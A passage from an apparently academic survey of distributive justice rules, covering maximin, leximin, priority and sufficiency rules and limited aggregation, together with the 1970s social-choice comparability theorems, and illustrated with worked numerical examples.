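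The second condition makes the argument less decisive against utilitarians. If people care little about gains above the minimum, those gains add little to total wellbeing, and the sum rule will usually protect the minimum too. The economist Kenneth Arrow made a similar point about liberty in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973). He concluded that if everyone ranks liberty above all other goods, as Rawls supposed, adding up utilities will give liberty the same priority.

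Arrow also shows how Harsanyi's approach can lead to maximin. Let U be any positive measure of how good each position in society is, and let the observer's utility be −U^(−a), where a larger a means more aversion to risk. The observer then ranks societies as the power family does with γ = 1 + a, and this ranking approaches maximin as a grows without limit. With any finite a, the observer would accept a slightly lower minimum for a real gain elsewhere if the chance of ending up at the bottom were small enough.

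Rawls later distinguished maximin as a standard of fairness from maximin as a rule for uncertain choices. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) calls them "two very different things" and gives reasons for the first that do not depend on the second. Elsewhere, he developed the idea that people should agree only to principles they could still honour from the worst position. Those at the bottom of a utilitarian society may have to accept poor lives because others gain more, and Rawls doubted that they could do so willingly.

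### From the difference principle to leximin

In 1958 Rawls asked only that inequalities work to everyone's advantage. Mandle and Reidy (2015) explain in *Close-knitness* that he changed this wording because it suggests that the prospects of different income groups always rise and fall together. He called a society close-knit if they do. In a society that is not close-knit, a reform can help entrepreneurs without affecting unskilled workers, and maximin ranks the situations with and without the reform equally.

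For such cases Rawls stated a second version, which applies leximin to the prospects of the groups, and cited Amartya Sen's 1970 book on collective choice. He expected the second version to matter so rarely that he kept the simpler form. The French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm proposed the same ordering in the early 1970s under the name "practical justice". Economists preferred leximin because it satisfies strong Pareto. To apply it, they need to know only who is worse off than whom.

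They also dropped most of the restrictions. In their versions, the levels can measure wellbeing instead of primary goods, each person counts separately, and the rule can rank any set of outcomes.

Income tax was an early application of maximin. If high taxes discourage work, raising the rate eventually reduces the revenue available for the poor. Suppose taxable earnings are proportional to 1 − t, where t is the tax rate. Revenue is then proportional to t(1 − t) and peaks at a rate of 50 per cent. If the worst off live on transfers from this revenue, and taxpayers remain better off than the recipients, maximin sets the rate at the peak. The sum rule and every priority rule set it lower, because close to the peak a small tax cut takes almost nothing from the recipients and gives taxpayers a clear gain. The difference is moderate in this case, but it can become extreme when extra money barely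 raises the wellbeing of the worst off.

### A worst-off person who gains very little

Arrow describes medical procedures that keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, but cost so much that everyone else is reduced to poverty. Maximin appears to require these procedures as long as everyone else remains better off than the patients. More generally, Arrow notes that a person who can get little pleasure from anything, for physical or psychological reasons, may be the worst off and so become the "touchstone" of distribution policy, even though extra income does little for them.

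In his 1975 critique of Rawls, Harsanyi describes two patients with pneumonia and enough antibiotic for only one. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months of life. The cancer patient is worse off, so maximin gives that patient the drug and lets the other die. In another of Harsanyi's cases, a society has met everyone's basic needs and has some money left. Maximin requires spending it on training for a person with a severe intellectual disability, who would benefit only slightly, rather than on advanced teaching for a gifted mathematician, who would benefit greatly.

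Maximin may not give this answer in the pneumonia case. If we measure wellbeing over whole lives, as the formulas in the first section do, a healthy patient who dies at 20 may be worse off than a cancer patient who dies at 70, and maximin would then favour the younger patient. Arrow's example does not depend on how we measure wellbeing in this respect, because his patients are the worst off with or without the treatment.

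Under maximin, a badly off person who gains little from each unit of money can absorb much of a budget. Suppose one person is at wellbeing level 1 and gains 0.01 from each unit spent on them, while many others are at level 3 and would each gain 0.1 per unit. An agency that follows maximin spends the first 200 units on the person at level 1, raising them to level 3, a gain of 2. Spending the same money on the others would have produced a total gain of 20.

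Under a priority rule from the power family, a small gain at level 1 counts 3^γ times as much as the same gain at level 3. The gain at level 3 is ten times larger, so the agency starts with the worst-off person only if 3^γ exceeds 10, which means that γ is above about 2.1. It stops when the person reaches the level w at which (3/w)^γ = 10. If there are so many people at level 3 that their average barely moves, the spending is as follows:

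| Rule | Units spent on the worst-off person | Level that person reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Sum rule, or priority rule with γ = 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Priority rule, γ = 3 | 39 | 1.39 |
| Priority rule, γ = 5 | 89 | 1.89 |
| Priority rule, γ = 10 | 138 | 2.38 |
| Maximin or leximin | 200 | 3.00 |

Each rule leaves someone without help. With a budget of 200, maximin gives nothing to anyone at level 3, however many there are. The sum rule, and a priority rule with γ of 2 or less, give nothing to the person at level 1.

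Under maximin, the agency in this example moves on after 200 units. Suppose instead that each further unit of treatment helps less, so that B units bring the person to level 2 − 100/(100 + B). The first unit still adds about 0.01, but the person needs 900 units to reach 1.9 and 9,900 to reach 1.99, and never gets to 2. Maximin then requires the agency to spend its whole budget on this one person, however large the budget is. Under a priority rule, the agency stops at some point for any value of γ, because each further unit adds less. Leximin gives the same result as maximin here, since even a tiny gain to the worst off decides the ranking. The two rules differ only if the treatment stops working altogether. Leximin then directs the rest of the money to the next worst off, while maximin ranks every way of spending it as equally good.

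### Rawls's replies

Rawls raised the general problem in 1971 by imagining a choice in which the better off stand to gain or lose a billion dollars, but the right option under maximin depends on whether the worst off gain or lose a penny. He replied that such choices do not arise. He argued that in a society with equal liberties and open positions, the higher rewards of the better off pay for training and encourage effort, which benefits the worst off up to a point. He added that large inequalities tend to shrink as more people acquire skills.

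Arrow finds this claim plainly false as a description of policy. A government can cut both income tax for the rich and welfare payments, which benefits the rich at the expense of welfare recipients. Equal opportunity does not prevent this, because differences in inheritance, upbringing and luck remain. If everyone's prospects did always rise together, maximin and the sum rule would recommend the same policies, as Rawls acknowledged, and there would be little practical reason to choose maximin.

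Rawls's other reply, made in 1974, was that maximin applies to the design of a whole society and not to small-scale decisions, such as how a doctor should treat patients. This answers the pneumonia case. Harsanyi was unconvinced because he thought basic moral principles should not change with the number of people involved. The reply also leaves unclear whether maximin applies to decisions between these two scales, such as a national health service's rule for deciding which treatments to fund, which affects millions of people over their whole lives. Arrow's example is about such a rule.

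Later followers of Rawls have tried to fill this gap. *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation* (Gibson, 2021) proposes a theory for judging whether the procedures for allocating health care are fair, instead of directly setting who should get how much. This avoids absorption because it doesn't require a health service to maximise anybody's level. But comparing two budgets by their results still requires some other rule.

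The details of the difference principle provide more protection than either reply. Rawls measured the position of the least advantaged by the average prospects of a large group. If that group has 10,000 members, raising one of them by 2 units raises the average by only 0.0002. Money raises the average more when it goes to members who gain more from it. Within the group, the principle therefore works like the sum rule, which prevents one person from absorbing the budget but may leave that person with nothing.

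The index of primary goods has a similar effect. A very sick person with an average income is not among the least advantaged, so they have no special claim to expensive treatment. Arrow's example is a haemophiliac who needs about $4,000 of treatment a year to be nearly as safe from bleeding as other people. On Rawls's index, this person is as well off as a healthy person with the same income. We could add health to the index, but then we would have to decide how much income makes up for how much illness, the kind of comparison that primary goods were supposed to avoid. Adding health could also make the people Arrow described the worst off again.

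So Rawls can defend his own principle against many of these examples, but his defence depends on features that maximin and leximin lack. An agency that ranks outcomes by individual wellbeing can't use that defence.

### Large losses for one person and slight gains for many

A rule between these extremes could let small benefits add up in most cases but refuse to impose a large loss on a badly off person for the sake of slight benefits to people who are doing well. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave a well-known example of such a refusal in 1998. Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him immediately, no matter how many people are watching.

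Neither the sum rule nor any priority rule can guarantee this. Suppose we can either raise one person from level 1 to level 2 or raise each of many people at level 3 by 0.01. Under the sum rule, 101 people are enough to outweigh the one. A priority rule with γ = 2 requires 452, and one with γ = 5 requires about 5,700. A higher γ increases the number required, but some finite number is always enough.

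In *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010) prove that a rule with such a guarantee is hard to keep moderate. They combine the guarantee with weak Pareto, the milder form of Pigou–Dalton and *replication invariance*. Replication invariance says that copying everyone in a population the same number of times, at the same levels of wellbeing, doesn't change the ranking of outcomes. For example, a policy that is better for one town should also be better for a hundred identical towns.

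To see how these conditions interact, suppose we accept letting any number of well-off people lose 0.01 each whenever this raises someone at the bottom by 1. Now take 100,000 copies of a population in which one person is at level 1 and everyone else is at level 10.

1. Raise one of the 100,000 people at the bottom from 1 to 2, and take 0.01 from every well-off person. By the guarantee, the result is at least as good.
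2. Share that gain equally among all 100,000 people at the bottom, so that each gains 0.00001. By Pigou–Dalton, this is no worse.
3. Repeat both steps 500 times. The people at the bottom are now at 1.005, and the well-off people have fallen from 10 to 5.
4. By replication invariance, the same ranking holds in the original population. Raising one person from 1 to 1.005 therefore justifies lowering everyone else from 10 to 5.

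The argument assumes that people at level 5 still count as well off. It began with a large gain for one person and slight losses for others, and ended with a tiny gain and large losses. In general, the rule must agree with maximin whenever the lowest levels differ. Anyone who objects to the worst off absorbing all resources therefore has to allow slight gains to outweigh a large loss if enough people receive them, or give up one of the other conditions.

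Sakamoto (2023, revised January 2025) derives leximin from a stronger guarantee in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Satisfy the Principles*. For every gain to a worse-off person, however small, there must be some smaller loss that any number of better-off people should bear. For a fixed population, leximin is the only rule that satisfies this guarantee together with anonymity, strong Pareto and replication invariance. The proof does not need Pigou–Dalton because the guarantee already covers tiny gains.

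### Rules that give up replication invariance

These economists are most willing to drop replication invariance. Fleurbaey and Tungodden suggest a rank-weighted rule in which each person's weight is a constant fraction of the weight of the next worse-off person. The weights then have a finite sum even in an infinite population, so one large gain to the worst-off person can outweigh the combined losses of better-off people.

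Sakamoto objects that this rule ignores most people in a large population. Suppose each person's weight is 1.01 times that of the next better-off person, and the weights apply to the square roots of wellbeing. In a population of a million, one person is at 90, 999 are at 100, and 999,000 are at 300. The rule ranks this outcome below one in which everyone is at 100. Moving to the equal outcome would give one person 10 more units and leave 999,000 people with 200 fewer each.

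Sakamoto therefore asks what kind of adding up a moderate rule can still allow. One option is to accept a slight loss for one person if some fixed number of people gain enough. This conflicts with the guarantee even without replication invariance. Suppose gains of 0.1 for each of ten people justify a loss of 0.05 for anyone, and the guarantee is as before. In a population of 20 poor people and 4,200 well-off people, raising each poor person by 1 lowers every well-off person by a total of 0.2. Each poor person then gives up 0.05 on 21 occasions, each time giving 0.1 to every member of a different group of ten, so that every well-off person gains once. Overall, each poor person has lost 0.05 and each well-off person 0.1, so everyone is worse off, although each step was supposedly no worse than the last.

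The conflict disappears if the gains must go to a fixed share of the population, such as half, instead of a fixed number. Sakamoto proves that some rules satisfy this requirement, the guarantee, anonymity, strong Pareto and the milder Pigou–Dalton together. One of them gives an outcome the score

λ × (sum of wᵢ − θ over everyone below θ) + (1 − λ) × (mean wellbeing).

The first part adds up shortfalls below a poverty threshold θ, and λ sets its weight. A person's effect on the mean shrinks as the population grows, but their effect on the sum of shortfalls doesn't. With λ = 0.2 and a thousand people, a unit of wellbeing counts 251 times as much below the threshold as above it.

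This rule limits absorption but doesn't eliminate it. If the threshold is 2 in the budget example, the agency spends 100 units raising the worst-off person to the threshold, then turns to the people at level 3. In the version where the person never reaches level 2, the agency stops after about 400 units, when another unit would do more good elsewhere.

Giving up replication invariance, however, means that merging two identical regions can change whether they should accept a policy. Suppose a region has ten people and the same λ and θ, and a policy would raise one person from 1 to 2 and take half a unit from each of the other nine, who stay above the threshold. The policy changes the score by 0.28 − 0.36, so the region should reject it. If two such regions merge, the change becomes 0.48 − 0.36 and they should accept it, although nobody's situation is any different. Sakamoto lets λ depend on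 population size, but by the earlier theorem no choice of λ can remove every conflict of this kind.

Sakamoto also points out that the rule permits a version of Omelas, the city in Ursula Le Guin's story whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. With λ = 0.2 and a threshold of 0, lowering one person from 0 to −100 is an improvement if it raises everyone else in a very large population from 100 to 200. Sakamoto suggests capping how much each person's wellbeing can contribute to the mean, but then large gains for people already well off count for almost nothing.

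### Adding up only comparable claims

Other writers keep the judgement about Jones but change how they add up benefits. In *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne ask whether we can give the worst off some priority, short of absolute priority, without adding up small benefits. In 2014 the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve defended a view now known as limited aggregation. Each person has a claim to help, which is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they are. We add up claims, but ignore any that are much weaker than the strongest claim on the other side. Voorhoeve's test is whether a person could reasonably put their own weaker claim before a stranger's stronger one. A person could reasonably refuse to lose a leg to save a stranger's life, but could not reasonably refuse to put up with a headache to save it.

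This view gives plausible answers in most of the cases above. The football viewers' claims are too weak to count against Jones, however many viewers there are. The healthy pneumonia patient has a claim at least comparable to the cancer patient's and would gain many more years. In Arrow's example, the procedures make everyone else poor, so these people have claims strong enough to count, and there are many of them.

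Limited aggregation also depends on how a benefit is divided, which the other rules mostly ignore. In the budget example, the 200 units that would raise one person from 1 to 3 could instead give 200 people 0.1 each or ten people 2 each, for a total of 20 either way. A supporter of limited aggregation could help the worst-off person rather than the 200, because gains of 0.1 are too small to count against a gain of 2, but help the ten people rather than the worst-off person.

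The view has a serious formal problem. Suppose that a person's claim to keep their life has strength 100, to keep a leg 10, and to keep a finger 1, and that a claim counts only if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim. We can save one life, 20 legs or 300 fingers.

- The legs beat the life, by 200 to 100.
- The fingers beat the legs, by 300 to 200.
- The life beats the fingers, because a finger is too weak a claim to count against a life.

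These judgements form a cycle, so they violate transitivity, and no social welfare function can represent them. If all three options are available, a supporter can ignore the fingers, since a life is at stake, and save the legs. But if saving the life then becomes impossible, the fingers count again and the supporter should switch to saving the fingers, even though nothing has changed for the people who would lose legs or fingers. Defenders accept this because they think whether a claim matters depends on what else is at stake. An agency that compared budget proposals two at a time could still reach any of the three results, depending on the order of the proposals.

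## What each rule must know about people: the comparability theorems of the 1970s

The cycle of lives, legs and fingers began by assigning numbers to the strength of different people's claims. Every rule so far depends on some comparison between people, but leximin compares their levels of wellbeing, while the sum rule compares their gains and losses. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen introduced a framework for working out which comparisons each rule requires. Over the next ten years, he and others used it to prove that a given kind of information about wellbeing sometimes leaves only one acceptable rule.

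### Rescaling the numbers

Different numbers can represent the same facts, as 20 °C and 68 °F represent the same temperature. Sen's framework therefore requires *invariance*, which means that a rule must rank outcomes the same way after any rescaling that preserves the meaning of the wellbeing numbers. When the numbers carry less information, more rescalings preserve their meaning, so the requirement is stricter, as Nebel (2021) explains in *Utils and Shmutils*.

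| Meaningful comparisons between people | Example | Rescalings that preserve the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | Maya is better off in X than in Y | A separate increasing transformation for each person |
| Levels | Maya is better off in X than Tom is in Y | One increasing transformation for everyone |
| Gains and losses | Maya gains more from X than Tom loses | Multiply all figures by one positive number, then add a constant to each person's figures, which may differ between people |
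| Levels and gains | Both of the last two statements | Multiply all figures by one positive number, then add one constant to all of them |
| Ratios to a meaningful zero | Maya is twice as well off as Tom | Multiply all figures by one positive number |

The next table compares P1 (1, 4, 9, 10) and P2 (2, 4, 8, 9), two of the four policies from the first section. It shows which one each rule ranks higher after various changes to the figures. The rank weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and bold marks a reversal.

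| Change to the figures | Sum | Leximin | Rank-weighted | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | P1 | P2 | P2 | P2 |
| Multiply all by 10 | P1 | P2 | P2 | P2 |
| Add 10 to all | P1 | P2 | P2 | **P1** |
| Take the square root of all | **P2** | P2 | P2 | P2 |
| Square all | P1 | P2 | **P1** | **P1** |
| Add 100 to the first person's figures | P1 | **P1** | **P1** | **P1** |

Adding 10 to each level changes P1 to (11, 14, 19, 20) and P2 to (12, 14, 18, 19). The first person's gain under P2 is now from 11 to 12 instead of from 1 to 2. The square root rises more slowly at the higher levels, so the priority rule now prefers P1, by 15.89 to 15.81. Both totals rise by 40, so the sum rule still prefers P1, and the order of the levels doesn't change, so leximin still prefers P2.

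Taking square roots reverses the sum rule's ranking, because the rule now adds the same numbers that the priority rule added before. This is one source of John Broome's doubt that the two rules differ. Leximin's ranking changes only in the last row, where the first person's figures move relative to everyone else's. The second person, at 4 under both policies, becomes the worst off, so leximin compares the next lowest level, which is 9 under P1 and 8 under P2, and ranks P1 higher.

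### No comparisons: Arrow's dictator

After Robbins's challenge, many economists did without comparisons of wellbeing between people. In 1951 Arrow asked whether a rule could still rank outcomes acceptably. He required the rule to work for every possible combination of individual rankings and to respect unanimous preferences. He also required *independence*, the condition from the first section that the ranking of two outcomes can't depend on a third. Arrow proved that with at least three outcomes, the only rules that meet these conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's strict preference always decides.

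Suppose a population has two people, Maya and Tom, and that X is better for Maya and Y is better for Tom. If we may rescale each person's figures separately, we can turn this conflict into any other in which they disagree, including one where X spares Maya a headache but kills Tom. A rule whose ranking is unaffected by such rescaling must therefore favour the same person in every conflict or rank the options as tied in every conflict. They can't always be tied, because a version of X that was slightly better for both people would then tie with Y, and so with X itself, even though both people prefer it. So the rule must always favour Maya or always favour Tom when they disagree.

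Measuring the strength of each person's preferences on a private scale doesn't help. In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) explain that such a scale is informative only when we can compare at least two of a person's gains. Independence lets us look at only two outcomes at a time. Each person then has just one gain, and because the unit is private, that gain can have any size.

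Anonymity rules out a dictator, but d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) prove in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* that an anonymous ranking of wellbeing lists made without comparing wellbeing between people must treat all lists as equally good. Hammond (1976) argues in *Why ethical measures of inequality need interpersonal comparisons* that an ethical measure of income inequality corresponds to a ranking of income distributions, so no such measure can exist if the only possible rankings are dictatorial.

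### Comparable levels: leximin

Sen's framework allows comparisons between people that Arrow's excluded, beginning with comparisons of their levels of wellbeing. In another 1976 paper, the economist Peter Hammond proposed *Hammond equity*, a principle for conflicts between two people when nobody else is affected. If one person is worse off than the other under both options, the option that is better for that person is at least as good, however little they gain and however much the other loses. The principle resembles Pigou–Dalton, but the gain doesn't have to equal the loss.

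Hammond showed that leximin is the only rule that satisfies this principle along with independence, strong Pareto and anonymity. Comparing P1 (1, 4, 9, 10) with P4 (3, 4, 4, 4) shows how the proof works.

1. Starting from P1, raise the first person from 1 to 2 and lower the third from 9 to 4. By Hammond equity, (2, 4, 4, 10) is at least as good.
2. Raise the first person to 2.5 and lower the fourth from 10 to 4. Again, (2.5, 4, 4, 4) is at least as good.
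3. Raise the first person to 3. By strong Pareto, the result, which is P4, is better.

Anonymity lets us list people from worst to best off in both outcomes. The same steps then work whenever the lowest levels differ. If the lowest levels are equal, we keep the worst-off person's level unchanged and start with the second worst off.

The proof uses no invariance condition, so it applies even if we can compare gains as well as levels. But Hammond equity is a very strong premise. In *Equity Principles and Interpersonal Comparison of Well-being*, Sakamoto (2020) gives a short proof that no continuous rule can satisfy both Hammond equity and strong Pareto. By strong Pareto, (1, 3) is better than (1, 2). For any ε between 0 and 1, Hammond equity makes (1 + ε/2, 2) at least as good as (1, 3), and strong Pareto makes (1 + ε, 2) better than (1 + ε/2, 2), so (1 + ε, 2) is better than (1, 3). As ε shrinks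 to zero, continuity requires (1, 2) to be at least as good as (1, 3), which contradicts the first ranking.

d'Aspremont and Gevers found a way to derive the principle from the limits on information. Suppose that only levels are comparable, and that a worse-off person would rise from 1 to 2 while a better-off person fell from 9 to 8. All that matters is the order of the four numbers. A single increasing transformation can turn 1, 2, 8 and 9 into 1, 1.01, 2 and 100, so the rule must give the same answer when the worse-off person gains 0.01 and the better-off person loses 98. Separability and anonymity extend this to any two people, whatever the levels of the others. Ties are impossible for the same reason as in Arrow's case.

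So either the worse-off person wins every conflict of this kind, or the better-off person does. If the better-off person always wins, the rule is leximax, which compares the best-off people first. D'Aspremont and Gevers exclude leximax directly by axiom, which leaves only leximin. They point out that leximin is still a kind of dictatorship, but the dictator is now the lowest position at which the two outcomes differ rather than a particular person.

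A supporter of leximin cannot apply Hammond equity only to conflicts between two people if the rule relies on levels, works for every pattern of wellbeing and satisfies independence. Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, shows that if such a rule gives priority to the worse off in two-person conflicts, it must do so in all others, including those where one person's small gain imposes large losses on millions.

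### Comparable gains: the sum rule

If only gains and losses are comparable, adding a constant to one person's figures in both outcomes can't change the ranking. Only the sum rule satisfies this condition together with independence, strong Pareto and anonymity. d'Aspremont and Gevers adapted the proof from work by the mathematician John Milnor on decisions under uncertainty. The proof shows that any two lists with the same total are equally good, such as (1, 5, 9) and (4, 4, 7), which both add up to 15.

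1. Subtract the smaller figure in each position from both lists: 1 from the first, 4 from the second and 7 from the third. This leaves (0, 1, 2) and (3, 0, 0), and the ranking is unchanged.
2. Sort both lists, as anonymity allows, to get (0, 1, 2) and (0, 0, 3).
3. Subtract the smaller figures again. This leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are the same list once we sort them.

The original lists are therefore equally good. If one list has a higher total, we can lower its levels until the totals match. The lowered list is as good as the other, and by strong Pareto the original is better than both.

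d'Aspremont and Gevers conclude that leximin and the sum rule differ only in the information they use, since both satisfy all the other axioms in the paper. It is tempting to infer that we should choose between them by asking what we can measure. But someone who can compare levels perfectly well might still adopt the sum rule because they think levels are morally irrelevant. The invariance condition for gains makes that judgement on their behalf. If we may add a different constant to each person's figures, the figures no longer show who is badly off, and no rule that uses them can favour that person. d'Aspremont and Gevers acknowledge that this condition builds in the sum rule's indifference to distribution. They also reject the idea of adopting leximin to save on data, because they doubt that comparing levels costs any less than comparing gains.

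### Levels and gains together

If both levels and gains are comparable, fewer rescalings are allowed, so more rules are unaffected by them. d'Aspremont and Gevers ended their 1977 paper by asking which of these rules satisfy the other axioms. Deschamps and Gevers soon found that, with at least three people, strong Pareto, anonymity and separability leave only leximin, leximax and rules that always prefer the higher total but may break ties in some other way. Maskin's 1978 theorem adds continuity, which leaves only the sum rule.

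The priority rule satisfies all these principles, so invariance must exclude it. Suppose a rule adds up g(w) across people, where w is a person's wellbeing level and g is smooth. Let s(w) be the slope of g, which measures how much a small gain counts at level w. If adding a constant to everyone's level changes no ranking, then s(1)/s(2) = s(2)/s(3). If doubling everyone's level changes no ranking either, then s(1)/s(2) = s(2)/s(4). So s(3) = s(4), and gains count equally at levels 3 and 4. Shifting and stretching the scale can turn 3 and 4 into any other two levels, so gains count equally everywhere and g is a straight line.

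Anyone who wants a continuous rule that favours the worse off must therefore give up separability or add information. Rank-weighted rules give up separability. In the table above, they give the same result after everyone's wellbeing is increased by 10 or multiplied by 10, because neither change affects the order of people from worst off to best off.

In 1980 Roberts showed that similar results hold under weaker assumptions. If a rule satisfies independence and weak Pareto, and adding the same constant to all figures never changes its ranking, then there is a single continuous ranking of wellbeing lists that constrains the rule. Whenever that ranking puts one list strictly above another, the rule must do so too. Where the continuous ranking has ties, other considerations may decide. d'Aspremont and Gevers note that for leximin the continuous ranking is maximin. Hammond's 1999 note, *Roberts'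 Weak Welfarism Theorem*, makes a minor correction to the original result.

### Why the power family needs a zero

A meaningful zero lets us say that "Maya is twice as well off as Tom", and the only allowed rescaling is then to multiply everyone's figures by the same positive number. The power family's rankings don't change under this rescaling. With square roots, for example, multiplying all figures by 10 multiplies every distribution's score by √10, so the order stays the same. Nebel notes that no priority rules outside the power family have this property, which is the main reason the legal scholar Matthew Adler prefers the family.

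When γ = 1, even the units can differ between people, because the rule ranks outcomes by the product of the levels. The product is 360 for P1 and 576 for P2. Multiplying the first person's figures by 10 raises both products tenfold and leaves P2 ahead. But adding 10 to all the figures gives 58,520 for P1 and 57,456 for P2, which reverses the ranking, so this rule also needs a fixed zero point.

That zero is hard to choose. A common choice is a life that is neither worth living nor worth not living, but some lives are probably worse than that and would get negative numbers. Nebel points out that the power family's formula is often undefined for negative numbers and gives absurd results where it is defined. At γ = 3, making miserable people worse off counts as an improvement. At γ = ⅔, so does taking wellbeing from the most miserable people and giving it to those who are slightly less miserable.

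We could instead put zero at the worst possible life, but Nebel doubts that there is one, since any life could contain more suffering. We could also reset zero in each choice to the lowest level that anyone could reach. Suppose that Ann and Bob have equally miserable lives, and we can give each of them one unit or give Bob three. With zero at their current level, the square-root rule ranks (1, 1) above (0, 3). Now add a third option that would make both of them worse off by 100. Zero drops by 100, so the first two options become (101, 101) and (100, 103), and the rule now ranks helping only Bob above helping both, even though the only change was to add an option that is worse for both of them.

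No other priority rule avoids the problem. Nebel, following the philosopher Campbell Brown, proves that a priority rule can't rank lists containing both positive and negative levels if multiplying all figures by the same positive number must leave its rankings unchanged. By continuity, some loss of w exactly offsets a gain of 1 for people at zero, so (1, −w, 0, 0) is as good as (0, 0, 0, 0). Doubling the figures makes (2, −2w, 0, 0) equally good. Under a priority rule, we improve this list by moving one unit from the first person to the third and w units from the fourth to the second, which gives (1, −w, 1, −w). But this list contains the original gain and loss twice, so by separability and anonymity it is only as good as (0, 0, 0, 0), which is a contradiction.

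Sufficiency rules need a different reference point. If we double all the figures in the four-policy example but leave the threshold at 5, P4 becomes (6, 8, 8, 8) and the headcount ranks it above P3, because all four people now seem to have enough. If the threshold also rises to 10, P3 stays first. The threshold must therefore be a level of wellbeing, such as that of a particular kind of life, not just a number. To apply the headcount, we then need to know only who has reached that level. For the shortfall version, we must also be able to compare gains below it, and if it uses square roots or another power function, we need a zero as well.

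### Does invariance ask too much?

The standard framework doesn't allow the threshold to move with the scale, even though this seems harmless. Sen noticed in 1977 that a rule in this framework can't distinguish doubling everyone's wellbeing from halving the unit, because it uses only the numbers. It is reasonable for the rule's ranking to stay the same when only the unit changes, but people who are twice as well off may no longer need the same priority.

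Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, give an example with two people. Someone might prefer (40, 70) to (50, 50) because the total is higher. If everyone's wellbeing then halves, the options become (20, 35) and (25, 25), and the same person might prefer the equal option because both people are now close to hardship. If we also halve the unit of measurement, the figures return to (40, 70) and (50, 50). The standard framework then requires the original ranking, although changing the unit has made no one better off. Morreau and Weymark respond by including the measuring scale in the information that a rule uses.

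Nebel objects that this gives us a different rule for each scale, and proposes treating wellbeing as a quantity with a unit, like mass. For example, priority rules can also use the function g(w) = −e^(−λw), which handles negative levels and needs no zero. With λ = 0.1 it narrowly ranks P2 above P1, but if we divide all the figures by 10 and keep λ the same, it ranks P1 first. Standard invariance therefore excludes it. On Nebel's view, λ is 0.1 *per unit of wellbeing*, so it has to change when the unit does, which keeps the ranking the same. He compares this to a tree that doubles in height every year. The formula for its growth mentions a year, but that doesn't make the year the only correct unit of time.

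This reply also weakens the theorem about levels. A rule that first counts how many people have enough and then breaks ties by leximin is neither leximin nor leximax. Yet it satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity and separability, and it relies only on comparisons of levels, including comparisons with a threshold life. The theorem excludes it only because, under the invariance condition, no level can be special.

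*Ethics without numbers* (Nebel, 2023) develops this point into a framework that replaces the numbers with the levels of wellbeing they represent. Nebel concludes that the invariance conditions are further constraints on how a rule may respond to real changes in people's lives, and don't follow from limits on what we can measure. He thinks we can reasonably reject them, although he grants that a theory that satisfies them is better, other things being equal.

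The objection seems right to me as far as the logic goes, but it leaves practical work to do.

Someone still has to choose λ or the threshold. Nebel compares these constants to the gravitational constant, which physicists accept because their best theory needs it. But physicists can measure the gravitational constant, whereas we could only infer the value of λ from our judgements about particular cases.

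### Answers on a scale from 0 to 10

Many surveys ask people how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. Suppose an analyst uses the answers as wellbeing levels. Each rule then depends on different assumptions about them:

| Rule | What the answers must mean |
|---|---|
| Maximin, leximin | The same answer stands for the same level, whoever gives it |
| Sum | Every step, such as 2 to 3 or 7 to 8, is the same gain for everyone |
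| Rank-weighted | Both of the above |
| Sufficiency, headcount | One particular answer marks the same threshold for everyone |
| Priority, power family | Equal levels and equal steps, and an answer of 0 means zero wellbeing |

If Tom always answers one point higher than Maya would in the same circumstances, the sum rule still ranks policies correctly, but leximin may fail to identify him as the worst off when he is. If Tom instead reports a two-point change wherever Maya would report a one-point change, the sum rule gives his gains twice their proper weight.

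The power family's formula is also undefined for people who answer 0 when γ is 1 or more. Relabelling the 0–10 answers as 1–11 avoids this but changes the weights. At γ = 1, a small gain for someone who answers 1 counts four times as much as the same gain for someone who answers 4. After relabelling, their answers become 2 and 5, and the gain counts only 2.5 times as much.

Equal steps are a strong assumption too. Morreau and Weymark discuss surveys in which people rate their health as excellent, very good, good, fair or poor. Analysts often code these answers as 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, but if only their order means anything, 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1 would be just as valid. Suppose policy A leaves one patient in excellent health and another in poor health, while policy B leaves both in good health. Both policies total 6 under the first coding, but under the second, A totals 11 and B totals 6. Leximin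 prefers B under both codings.

In *Hammond's Equity Principle and the Measurement of Ordinal Inequalities*, Gravel, Magdalou and Moyes (2017) argue that Pigou–Dalton has no meaning for such data, because a gain and a loss that are equal on one scale can be unequal on another. Hammond equity keeps its meaning because it requires only that two people move closer together. They show that adding strong Pareto and anonymity to it leads to leximin. Without strong Pareto, one distribution is clearly less unequal than another only if, ignoring ties at both ends, its lowest level is higher and its highest level is lower. By this test, (1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9) is less unequal than (1, 2, 5, 5, 8, 9), even though its two middle people are further apart. Their results assume a continuous variable, and a survey with eleven possible answers raises further problems.

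### When people can't rank their own lives

Even comparing levels of wellbeing becomes difficult when people are unsure how to rank their own lives against alternatives. Burone and Decancq (2026) study this in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*. They measure wellbeing by *equivalent income*, the income that, with perfect health and social relations, would be as good for a person as their actual life. Someone who can't rank some of the alternatives has a range of equivalent incomes instead of a single figure.

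To rank everyone, an analyst has to turn each range into one number. Burone and Decancq use

(1 − α) × lower bound + α × upper bound,

where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose that Ann's range is €1,000 to €3,000 a month and Bob's is €1,400 to €1,800. Ann is worse off if α is below 0.25, and Bob is worse off if it is above 0.25. Burone and Decancq derive the formula from four axioms, but one of them already states that the bounds trade off at a constant rate, and none determines α.

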